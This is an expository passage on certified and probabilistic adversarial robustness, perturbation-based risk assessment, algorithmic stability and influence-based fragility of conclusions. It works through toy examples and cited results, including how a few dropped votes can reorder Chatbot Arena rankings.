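The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on the network's values layer by layer. Consider a network with one feature x and the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and a positive score means "yes". With x = 1 and r = 0.2, the first term lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that the answer is "yes" for every input between 0.8 and 1.2. With r = 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though the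 true score is exactly 0.5 for all these inputs. It fails because the method combines the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second, and no single input produces both.

Tighter methods track how the terms depend on x, or split the perturbation set into smaller pieces and bound each piece separately. With unlimited time, splitting can settle every case. But exact checking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all networks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. An image that the verifier can't settle in time counts as uncertified, even if no error exists.

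Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put search and certification into one chain of inequalities:

$$\text{loss found by search} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

The share of images for which the search finds no misclassified perturbation is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and the share certified as correct under every allowed perturbation is a lower limit. Melis and colleagues measured both for two networks on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 in the maximum norm. One network had learned from examples found by search, and the other had learned partly from the first network and partly by minimising interval bounds.

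| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| On examples found by search | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| With interval bounds | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The second network's worst-case accuracy on these images is between 35.8% and 36.7%. For the first network, the search shows only that worst-case accuracy is at most 42.0%. The "about 0%" is a rough figure, because the verifier tried ten images and certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with the verifier certifying up to 26% of all images.

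Certified training makes a network easier to verify, but the second network's ordinary accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at this radius has stalled, and that methods from several years ago remain competitive after careful tuning. They warn that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation data, the results on CIFAR-10 were consistently worse. Tuning on the test set leaves each image's certificate valid, but it biases the share of images certified, as it would any other test score.

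### Certification by random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, runs h on the noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that h gives this label to a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p_A is above 1/2, the prediction of g stays the same for every alteration with a Euclidean size below

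$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Altering x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a given p_A, the shift does most damage if a flat boundary separates the label from the others and δ points straight at it. In that case the probability of the label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other boundary leaves a higher probability.

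Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the evaluator replaces it with a lower confidence limit computed from the sampled copies. Suppose σ = 0.25 and h gives the same label to all 100 noisy copies. The zero-error calculation for test sets then gives a lower limit of 97% for p_A at 95% confidence, so R is 0.47. With 100,000 copies and no disagreement, R rises to only 1.00. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took over 1,500 hours of GPU time.

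The guarantee applies to g, and h may still fail under tiny alterations. It ensures only that g's label stays the same, even if that label is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the images that g labels correctly. Jung and Szyller measured an average certified radius of 0.449 for a smoothed classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On training images whose labels they had deliberately switched, the average was only 0.061, so an average radius can hide much weaker guarantees for particular points. When they searched for perturbations that would restore the original labels, they found none within a certified radius.

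The methods differ in which side of the worst-case loss they bound:

| Method | Result for the worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Linear formula, or trying every alteration | exact value |
| Random sampling or gradient search | lower bound |
| Interval bound propagation | upper bound |
| Splitting the set until every piece is settled | exact answer on whether an error exists |
| Randomised smoothing | upper bound on the 0/1 loss of g, at a chosen confidence level |

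### Current results on CIFAR-10

The most widely reported setting is CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 in the maximum norm. In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry classified 73.71% of test images correctly under attack and 93.68% without it. An ordinary network on the same list scored 0% under attack and 94.78% without it. The record dates from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024. The attacks search for perturbations that cause errors and can miss some, so 73.71% is an upper limit on that network's worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy at the same radius is much lower. The highest figure in Melis and colleagues' comparison was 40.39%, from a network with a special architecture.

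A worst-case score counts an image as a failure if any allowed perturbation makes the prediction wrong, whether one perturbation in a billion does so or half of them do. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the probability that the prediction remains correct under a random perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this measure as a way to balance average and worst-case performance.

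*PRBench* is the first benchmark built around this measure. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven image datasets, using ordinary training, training on random noise, and several kinds of adversarial training. They made 100 randomly altered copies of each test image at each of four radii. One of their scores is the average share of altered copies that a model gets right, and another is the share of images for which the failure rate stays below a threshold, such as 1%. A hundred copies are too few to apply a 1% threshold reliably to one image, because an image with a true failure rate of 3% would show at most one failure about 19% of the time. The average score is much more precise because it pools the copies of thousands of images.

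Both scores include only images that the model classifies correctly before any alteration. To compare models on the whole test set, the average score has to be multiplied by ordinary accuracy. The table does this for three networks with the same architecture (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, with uniform random noise:

| | Ordinary training | Training on random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
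| Correct on unaltered images | 94.9% | 94.2% | 83.8% |
| Correct under AutoAttack (8/255) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.3% |
| Average score, noise up to 8/255 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Average score × accuracy, 8/255 | 92.6% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| Average score, noise up to 0.12 | 47.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% |
| Average score × accuracy, 0.12 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |

The ordinary network withstands 97.6% of random alterations but fails on every image under attack. Linear classifiers show how this is possible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If all the weights have the same size, the worst alteration lowers the margin by 96 times the standard deviation of the change from uniform noise of the same radius. The small effects of random noise mostly cancel out, while in an attack they all lower the margin.

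Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The averages support this, but the products show that whether it holds depends on the size of the noise. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy on all noisy copies is about nine percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, because it misclassifies more images even without noise. (Noise may occasionally correct a wrong answer, so the products are slight underestimates.) At 0.12, almost four times as much noise, the adversarially trained network is far ahead. The network trained on noise would be the better choice for someone who expects only weak random noise, but not for someone who expects an attacker.

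### Choosing the norm, radius and label rule

No calculation can show that 8/255 in the maximum norm is the right test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether the standard setting is suitable.

The chosen norm excludes many changes that people would consider small. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some colour values by the full 255 levels, far more than the 8 that the usual set allows. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), state-of-the-art models are vulnerable to shifts and rotations, and changes in hue and saturation can reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

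Results measured in different norms are also hard to compare. The average smoothing radius of 0.449 is a Euclidean distance, while 8/255 (about 0.031) is a maximum-norm limit on the change to each colour value. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a radius of 0.449 covers every alteration in the maximum norm only up to about 2/255.

The perturbation radius can affect results more than several years of improvements in method. Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, training a separate network for each radius. The older methods in their comparison certified between 56.0% and 64.6% at 2/255.

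Keeping the original label assumes that people would still give the altered image that label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reported the 73.71% record, tested this by showing people the altered images that its best network had misclassified. People also misclassified many of them. Some of the network's remaining errors therefore occur because the original label no longer fits the altered image, and the paper argues for attacks that account for whether the image is still valid.

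RobustBench uses the same perturbation set for every model in a category so that the models can be compared. Other evaluators vary the setting to see whether their conclusions still hold. *PRBench* uses four radii and, for some models, three kinds of noise. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench models under three norms because a single norm can hide a model's worst failures. When developers know how a model will be used, they can base the perturbation set on measurements. For example, if they measure how far users of a phone app tilt their cameras and find tilts of up to 15 degrees, they can test those angles. This is a better reason for choosing a range than its use in earlier papers.

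## How do the two assessments score the same hypotheses?

The figure by Jung and colleagues shows one hypothesis passing through two training points, but infinitely many others would pass through them too. Take the training points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), squared error as the loss, and three candidates:

- a(x) = x, a straight line
- b(x) = sign(x), a step that equals −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x
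- c(x) = x³, a curve that is flat near 0 and steep further out

All three hypotheses have a training error of 0, so ERM cannot choose between them. This is a small case of underspecification, which *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution. Here, the hypotheses already make different predictions within that distribution.

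### Risks under three distributions

Suppose that x follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and the true rule is y = x. Then a is always right and has a risk of 0. The squared error of b is (sign(x) − x)² = 1 − 2|x| + x². The average of |x| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and the average of x² is 1, so the risk of b is 1 − 1.596 + 1 = 0.404. The squared error of c is (x³ − x)² = x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². The averages of x⁶, x⁴ and x² are 15, 3 and 1, so its risk is 15 − 6 + 1 = 10.

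The two training points are just as compatible with the rule y = sign(x). If that is the true rule instead, the risks of a and b swap, becoming 0.404 and 0. The squared error of c becomes x⁶ − 2|x|³ + 1. The average of |x|³ is 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.596, so the risk of c is 15 − 3.19 + 1 = 12.8.

Most of c's risk comes from points far outside the training points. When the true rule is y = x, the 4.6% of draws with |x| above 2 contribute 87% of c's risk of 10. If x is instead distributed uniformly within 0.1 of −1 or 1, c's risk is much smaller. Points near 1 have the form x = 1 + u, with u between −0.1 and 0.1, and the calculation near −1 is the same with the signs reversed. The error of b is −u, so its risk is the average of u², which is 0.1²/3 = 0.0033. The error of c is (1 + u)³ − (1 + u) = 2u + 3u² + u³, and the average of its square is 0.014.

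The order of b and c can also change while the true rule stays y = x. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the risk of b is 1 − 1 + 1/3 = 0.333, and the risk of c is 1/7 − 2/5 + 1/3 = 0.076. The curve c is closer to the line than the step b when |x| is below 0.618, and most draws from this distribution fall in that range.

In practice, these risks have to be estimated from a test set. With standard normal x and the true rule y = x, c would have a smaller error than b on a single test point 46% of the time, even though c's risk is 25 times as high as b's. The squared error of c has a standard deviation of 84, so 100 test points would estimate its risk of 10 with a standard error of 8.4. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee here because the loss has no upper limit.

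### Losses on perturbed training points

The perturbed training loss requires neither p nor any new labels. Alter the training point x = 1 to 1 + u, where |u| is at most r, and keep the label 1. (The other training point gives the same losses.)

The error of a is u, so its worst-case loss is r², which is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 1.44 at r = 1.2. The step b predicts 1 as long as 1 + u is positive. This is always true at r = 0.5, so the loss is 0. At r = 1.2 the altered point can reach −0.2, where b predicts −1 and the loss is (−1 − 1)² = 4. The loss of c is largest when u = r, which gives (1.5³ − 1)² = 2.375² = 5.64 at r = 0.5 and (2.2³ − 1)² = 9.648² = 93.1 at r = 1.2.

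Random changes are much less damaging. If u is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the average loss of a is 0.5²/3 = 0.083, and b's is still 0. The error of c is 3u + 3u² + u³. When this is squared, the odd powers of u average to 0, so c's average loss is the average of 9u² + 15u⁴ + u⁶, which is 0.75 + 0.1875 + 0.0022 = 0.94.

The label could also change with x. If y = x holds for perturbed points too, a is always correct. At r = 0.5, the worst loss of b is (1 − 1.5)² = 0.25, and that of c is (3.375 − 1.5)² = 3.52.

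| Assessment | a(x) = x | b(x) = sign(x) | c(x) = x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, x standard normal, truth y = x | 0 | 0.404 | 10 |
| Risk, x standard normal, truth y = sign(x) | 0.404 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Risk, x within 0.1 of ±1, truth y = x | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.014 |
| Risk, x uniform from −1 to 1, truth y = x | 0 | 0.333 | 0.076 |
| Worst case, r = 0.5, original labels | 0.25 | 0 | 5.64 |
| Worst case, r = 1.2, original labels | 1.44 | 4 | 93.1 |
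| Average over changes up to 0.5, original labels | 0.083 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Worst case, r = 0.5, labels follow y = x | 0 | 0.25 | 3.52 |

With the original labels and r = 0.5, the perturbation test ranks b first whether the true rule is the line or the step, because the test doesn't use the true rule away from the training points. If the true rule is the line, b is the wrong choice for minimizing the risk.

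### The ranking changes with the radius

With the original labels, the worst-case loss of the line a is r² at every radius, while that of the step b is 0 below r = 1 and 4 above it. The step is therefore better up to r = 1, the line is better between 1 and 2, and the step is better again beyond 2.

Such reversals also occur elsewhere. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give two classifiers that both separate a toy data set perfectly. The first fails on half the points at one radius and at twice that radius. The second fails on none at the smaller radius and on all of them at the larger. They also prove that for any two disjoint sets of radii, there are a distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius in the first set and the other is better at every radius in the second.

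The same happened with real networks. Risse and colleagues compared four networks that others had trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, measuring error as the share of test images on which an attack succeeded. At a radius of 1/255 in the maximum norm, the adversarially trained network had the lowest error, 38% against 42% to 54% for the others. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92% against 73% to 91%.

More recent models show the same instability. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that varying the radius moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two in the maximum-norm ranking. They propose ranking models by a score that covers a range of radii, but the choice of range can also change the order. In the two-point example, averaging the worst-case loss over radii from 0 to 1 gives 0.33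 for a and 0 for b, while averaging from 0 to 2 gives 1.33 for a and 2 for b. Plotting the loss against the radius, as Risse and colleagues recommend, at least shows where the order changes.

### Keeping the labels can penalise the truth

If the true rule is y = x, a's loss of 0.25 penalises correct predictions, as the loss for the line through (1, 1) and (3, 2) did earlier. If the true rule is y = sign(x), b's loss of 4 at r = 1.2 also penalises a correct prediction, −1 at x = −0.2.

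*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the test with original labels "constant-in-the-ball" and the test with moving labels "exact-in-the-ball". Only the exact version always gives the true rule a robust risk of 0. The paper's most extreme example is a parity function, whose label depends on whether the number of ones among certain yes/no features is odd or even. Flipping any one of those features changes the true label, so under the constant version the true rule fails on every input once one flip is allowed.

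At a large enough radius, the original labels favour a hypothesis that ignores x altogether. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the perturbation set is the whole space, a constant function minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk. In the two-point example this happens as early as r = 1. The constant h(x) = 0 fits neither training point and has a loss of 1 at every radius. But from r = 1 on, both training points can move to x = 0. Whatever value v a hypothesis predicts there, its perturbed training loss is at least

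$$\frac{(v-1)^2 + (v+1)^2}{2} = v^2 + 1 \ge 1$$

No hypothesis can therefore beat the constant, although its risk is 1 under standard normal x with either true rule.

For straight lines, the change is abrupt. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives a counterpart, for numerical labels, of the worst-case formula for linear classifiers. Under this formula, the line h(x) = βx has a perturbed training loss of (|1 − β| + r|β|)². The best slope is 1 for every r below 1 and 0 for every r above 1, so as r passed 1, a learner that minimised this loss would switch from fitting the training data perfectly to predicting 0 for every input.

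### Which label rule is right?

Whether the label should change depends on what the alteration represents. Suppose that y is the temperature of a liquid and x is the reading of a thermometer, both measured from the same reference point. If the thermometer reads 0.5 too high, the temperature is still 1, and the line's prediction of 1.5 is wrong. If the liquid has warmed by 0.5 instead, the reading is the same but the temperature is 1.5, so the prediction is correct.

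Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) make this distinction for classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Comparing the prediction for an altered input with the original label suits corrupted measurements, where the aim is to recover that label. As a general definition, they prefer comparing the prediction with the altered input's true label, because only this comparison ensures that every failure is a misclassification of the altered input.

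The original labels can be too lenient as well as too strict. In the table, b gets 0 with the original labels but 0.25 when the labels follow y = x. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. If a hypothesis lists 20 yes/no features and the true rule needs only two of them, their formula gives an average of about 10 flips to change the hypothesis's prediction on a random input. Reaching an input that the hypothesis gets wrong takes only about one flip on average, because it is enough to switch on whichever of the two true features are absent.

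Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such errors in a classifier of handwritten digits. Its certificate guaranteed the original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 in the maximum norm, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. The researchers then altered digits by hand within that limit, and people agreed on a new label for 88% of them. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered digits, so the certificate, though valid, often guaranteed the wrong label.

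Part of the loss may be unavoidable even when a label should stay the same. Peng and Yang (2025) prove in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* that, for smooth true functions, even the best method's worst-case squared error includes a term proportional to r². The line's loss of r² is a simple example.

An experiment in Peng and Yang (2026), *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, separates this harm from the faults of a particular fit. They fitted a smooth curve to 80 noisy observations of y = x³ − x, with x uniform between −2 and 2. They then made two variants by changing the curve only at the 80 training inputs, moving its values to within about 0.9 of the observed labels in the first and to within 0.3 in the second. A fresh draw has probability 0 of hitting a training input exactly, so all three hypotheses had a median squared error of 0.072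 on unaltered test points. When x could change by up to 0.05, a test point could move onto a nearby training input, and the errors rose to 0.158 for the original curve, 0.203 for the first variant and 0.489 for the second. The true function would score about 0.06 under the same changes, because each test point keeps its original target. Most of the second variant's error therefore comes from its isolated spikes, which do not affect the risk.

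An evaluator rarely has the information needed to move the labels. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the exact version requires the true rule at points outside the training set, while the constant version requires only the original label. In the two-point example, anyone who knew the label at 1.5 could have added that point to the training set. If the true rule is y = x, that point would have ruled out two of the three candidates.

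A compromise is to keep the labels but allow only alterations that don't change the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses this restriction to define adversarial perturbations. If the truth is y = sign(x), the restriction excludes moves past 0, and b's loss at r = 1.2 falls from 4 to 0. If the truth is y = x, every move changes the label, so none are allowed and all three candidates score 0. The compromise therefore works better for categories than for numerical labels. It also requires some knowledge of where the true label changes. For photographs, the paper estimates this by treating directions towards training images of other classes as unsafe.

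## What does changing the training set before learning reveal?

The perturbation tests so far altered data points after learning, so the hypothesis stayed the same. An analyst can also alter the training set, run ERM again and compare the two hypotheses. With few training points, the difference can be large. For example, the line through (1, 1) and (3, 2) predicts 3 at x = 5. Raising the second label from 2 to 3 raises that prediction to 5.

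The loss function also matters. Suppose every candidate hypothesis ignores the features and predicts a constant. ERM chooses the mean of the training labels with squared error and the median with absolute error. For the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both are 3. If someone types 500 instead of 5, the mean rises to 102 while the median stays at 3. A bigger error would move the mean further, without limit.

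However, the median can be less stable than the mean. The labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. Changing one 0 to a 1 raises the mean to 0.6 and the median to 1. If all labels lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of m labels moves the mean by at most 1/m, but for any odd m it can move the median by 1.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this kind of sensitivity into a bound on the risk. Write z for a data point (x, y), L(h, z) for the loss of h on z, and h_S for the hypothesis learned from the training set S. A learning method has uniform stability β if removing one point from a training set never changes the loss on any data point by more than β:

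$$\big|L(h_S, z) - L(h_{S\setminus i}, z)\big| \le \beta \quad \text{for all } S,\ i \text{ and } z$$

If removing one training point changes the loss by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. For m training labels between 0 and 1, the mean has β = 2/m under squared error. The median has a β of at least 1/2 under absolute error for every odd m, because replacing one label can change the loss by 1. Xu and Mannor's notion of robustness instead keeps the hypothesis fixed and changes z, the point where the loss is measured.

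If all losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

$$\text{risk}(h_S) \;\le\; \text{training error} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For the mean, with M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.35 at m = 1,000 and 0.035 at m = 100,000. At m = 2 the margin is far above 1, so this bound, like the earlier ones, is uninformative for two points.

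We can show in a few lines why stability controls the generalisation gap. Let z′ be a fresh draw from p, and let S′ be the training set S with z_i replaced by z′.

1. The expected risk is E[L(h_S, z′)], because z′ played no part in learning h_S.
2. The expected training error is E[L(h_S, z_i)], provided that the method ignores the order of the training points.
3. Swapping the names of z_i and z′ turns S into S′, so the expected training error is also E[L(h_{S′}, z′)].

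Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{risk} - \text{training error}\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(h_S, z') - L(h_{S'}, z')\big]$$

Both terms on the right are losses on the same point z′, and they differ only in whether z′ replaced a training point before learning. The expected gap therefore equals the average effect of replacing one point, and uniform stability limits it to 2β.

Step 3 uses the i.i.d. assumption. The swap leaves the expected value unchanged only because z_i and z′ come from the same distribution and are both independent of the other training points. The bound for a single training set also uses independence, to show that the gap is rarely far from its expected value. The definition of β does not involve a distribution, so stability alone does not guarantee anything about new data. For example, a method that always returns h(x) = 0 has β = 0, but if every training label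 is 0 and every future label is 1, its training error is 0 and all its future predictions are wrong.

The mean is a convenient check on the identity. If the labels have variance σ², the mean's expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/m) on a fresh label and σ²(1 − 1/m) on a training label, so the expected gap is 2σ²/m. By contrast, the papaya lookup table is very unstable by this measure, even though replacing one training papaya changes its predictions for at most two papayas. One of these is z′ itself. If z′ is tasty, the table gets it wrong when it is absent from the training set and right when it is present. Half of all papayas are tasty, so the average effect is 1/2, which matches the generalisation gap found earlier.

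### Which methods are stable?

Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that plain ERM is generally not stable in their sense, so a stable method has to depart from it and accept some training errors. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the average loss. For linear hypotheses w·x with the penalty λ‖w‖², they prove that β is at most a²κ²/(2λm), where κ is the maximum length of x and a is the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the prediction. A larger λ makes learning more stable but also pulls the predictions towards 0.

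Such a penalty can also come from perturbing the features. Pfau and Jung point out that penalising the loss is equivalent to adding perturbed copies of the training points. For squared error, if ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance s² in each feature, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + s^2\|w\|^2$$

so learning from many noisy copies with their original labels has the same effect as a penalty with λ = s².

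Uniform stability is of little use for the 0/1 loss, because the loss on a point can only change by 0 or 1. If removing one training point changes one answer from right to wrong, β is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by applying a graded loss to the numerical score behind the classification. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, prove that a weaker form of stability is sufficient for generalisation, and both necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible in the candidate set as m grows.

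Weaker definitions of stability also cover some methods that uniform convergence cannot, such as the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. It takes a majority vote among the k training points closest to x, and its VC dimension is infinite. Removing a training point can change the prediction for a fresh draw only if that point is among the k nearest. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each of the m points is equally likely to be among them, so the probability of a change is at most k/m, or 0.5% for k = 5 and m = 1,000. The expected leave-one-out error, which is the error of cross-validation with m folds, is therefore within 0.005 of the expected risk. The training error can be much further off, since for k = 1 it is zero whenever all training inputs are different, whatever the risk.

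For methods whose β shrinks more slowly than 1/m, the 2002 bound is weak. If β = 1/√m, the term with 4mβ does not shrink at all as m grows. Feldman and Vondrak (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, removed most of this excess, leaving only logarithmic factors. In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the last factor of log m. If γ is the largest effect of replacing one point, the margin is now, up to constant factors,

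$$\gamma \ln(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

They also proved that no better bound of this kind holds for every uniformly stable method.

### Finding the few points that matter

Uniform stability considers every possible training set. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, start from the data set an analyst actually has and look for a small group of points whose removal would reverse the conclusion. Trying every group is impractical because there are over a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, and testing them all at one second per analysis would take more than 33 years.

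Their method approximates the effect of each removal. Give every point a weight w_i, which is normally 1, so that removing the point means setting its weight to 0. The parameters θ of the learned hypothesis minimise the weighted sum of the losses. For smooth losses, a small change in one weight moves them at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_i} \;=\; -\Big(\sum_{j} \nabla^2 L_j(\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1} \nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

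where L_j is the loss on point j. The gradient on the right measures how strongly point i pulls on the parameters, and the inverse matrix converts this pull into a movement. The resulting number for the quantity of interest is the point's influence score. It is a value of the influence function, which statisticians use to describe how an estimate reacts to a little extra weight at any given point.

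For the mean, the score is (y_i − mean)/m, which grows without limit as y_i moves away, so one outlier can shift the mean by any amount. The median's influence function is bounded for ordinary continuous distributions. For a regression line through the origin, the score is proportional to x_i times the prediction error, so a point is influential only when both its feature and its error are large.

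Removing a group of points changes the estimate by roughly minus the sum of their scores. The analyst uses the scores to choose the points whose removal should move the estimate furthest in the desired direction, removes them, and runs the analysis again to check. The approximation works well when the removed share is small. For one point among 1,000, the predicted change in the mean is only 0.1% too small. But with the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, the outlier's score is 79.6, so the predicted mean without it is 22.4, while the true mean is 2.5. Any reversal found in the second run is certain, because that run doesn't use the approximation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, as with searches for adversarial examples.

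### Why standard errors miss this

A standard error estimates how much the result would vary between random samples from p. Removing the most influential points is a deliberate change rather than a random one, so the two can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a coin lands heads 504,000 times in a million tosses. The share of heads is eight standard errors above one half, which is overwhelming evidence that the coin is biased. But removing 8,001 heads, or 0.8% of the data, leaves a majority of tails.

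The difference grows with the size of the data set, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m while the effect of removing the worst 1% of points does not shrink towards zero. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, that effect is about 0.027√m standard errors, which is 2.7 for 10,000 points and 27 for a million. The coin also shows that a fragile conclusion can still be true, since the coin's bias is real but small compared with the variation between tosses. Broderick and colleagues therefore advise against discarding fragile results, and suggest treating them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations.

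One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to 0.40 and the standard error to 3.19, so that household alone accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance. The change of sign matters little by itself, because the original confidence interval already included positive and negative effects. Removing 15 households had a more troubling result, a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55.

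They also reanalysed a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Oregon had allocated places by lottery, and the study found statistically significant benefits on all seven measures of health. Removing between 0.3% and 1.2% of the participants was enough to reverse the sign of each effect. The most fragile measure was the number of days in a month on which poor health did not interfere with normal activities. Removing 10 of about 22,000 people reduced its estimated gain of 1.3 days from 2.3 to 1.9 standard errors, just below the threshold for statistical significance. Reversing its sign required removing 73 people.

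### Votes on language models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied the method to rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, receives answers from two models and votes for the better one. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j to

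$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Choosing the scores that make the votes most probable is a form of ERM, so we can compute an influence score for each vote. Surprising votes have the most influence, other things being equal. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times as much influence on its score as a win.

In a data set of 57,477 human votes, removing two votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, change places. In each of these votes, one of the two had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed the membership of the top five. The table shows how many votes or games were enough to change the leader in this and other data sets:

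| Data set | Judges | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | none (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | none (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. This may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and they find that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. The basketball result also suggests that close scores matter, since the outcome of a game doesn't depend on careless voters. It makes sense to treat a narrow lead as a tie, because two models can swap places when neither is much better than the other.

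### New data as a perturbation of the training set

Removing or replacing a few points compares two data sets that are almost the same. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, extend the comparison to entirely new data. They call the training data S_in and the new data S_out, and look for bounds of the form

$$\text{loss}(S_{\text{out}}, h) \;\le\; \text{loss}(S_{\text{in}}, h) + \text{dissimilarity}(S_{\text{out}}, S_{\text{in}})$$

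where loss(S, h) is the average loss of h on the points in S. This is only a template, because anyone could make it true by defining the dissimilarity as the difference between the two losses. Their Theorem 1 fills it in for minimum-norm interpolation, a method that chooses the smallest hypothesis among all those with zero training error. For linear hypotheses w·x, the size is the length of w.

Let h_in be the smallest hypothesis that fits S_in exactly, and h_all the smallest that fits both data sets exactly. For squared error, and a norm that comes from an inner product, as length does,

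$$\text{loss}(S_{\text{out}}, h_{\text{in}}) \;\le\; D^2\big(\|h_{\text{all}}\|^2 - \|h_{\text{in}}\|^2\big)$$

D is the largest root-mean-square value that a hypothesis of norm 1 can take on the new inputs if it is zero at all the training inputs. It measures how much a hypothesis can still vary at the new inputs once its values at the training inputs are fixed.

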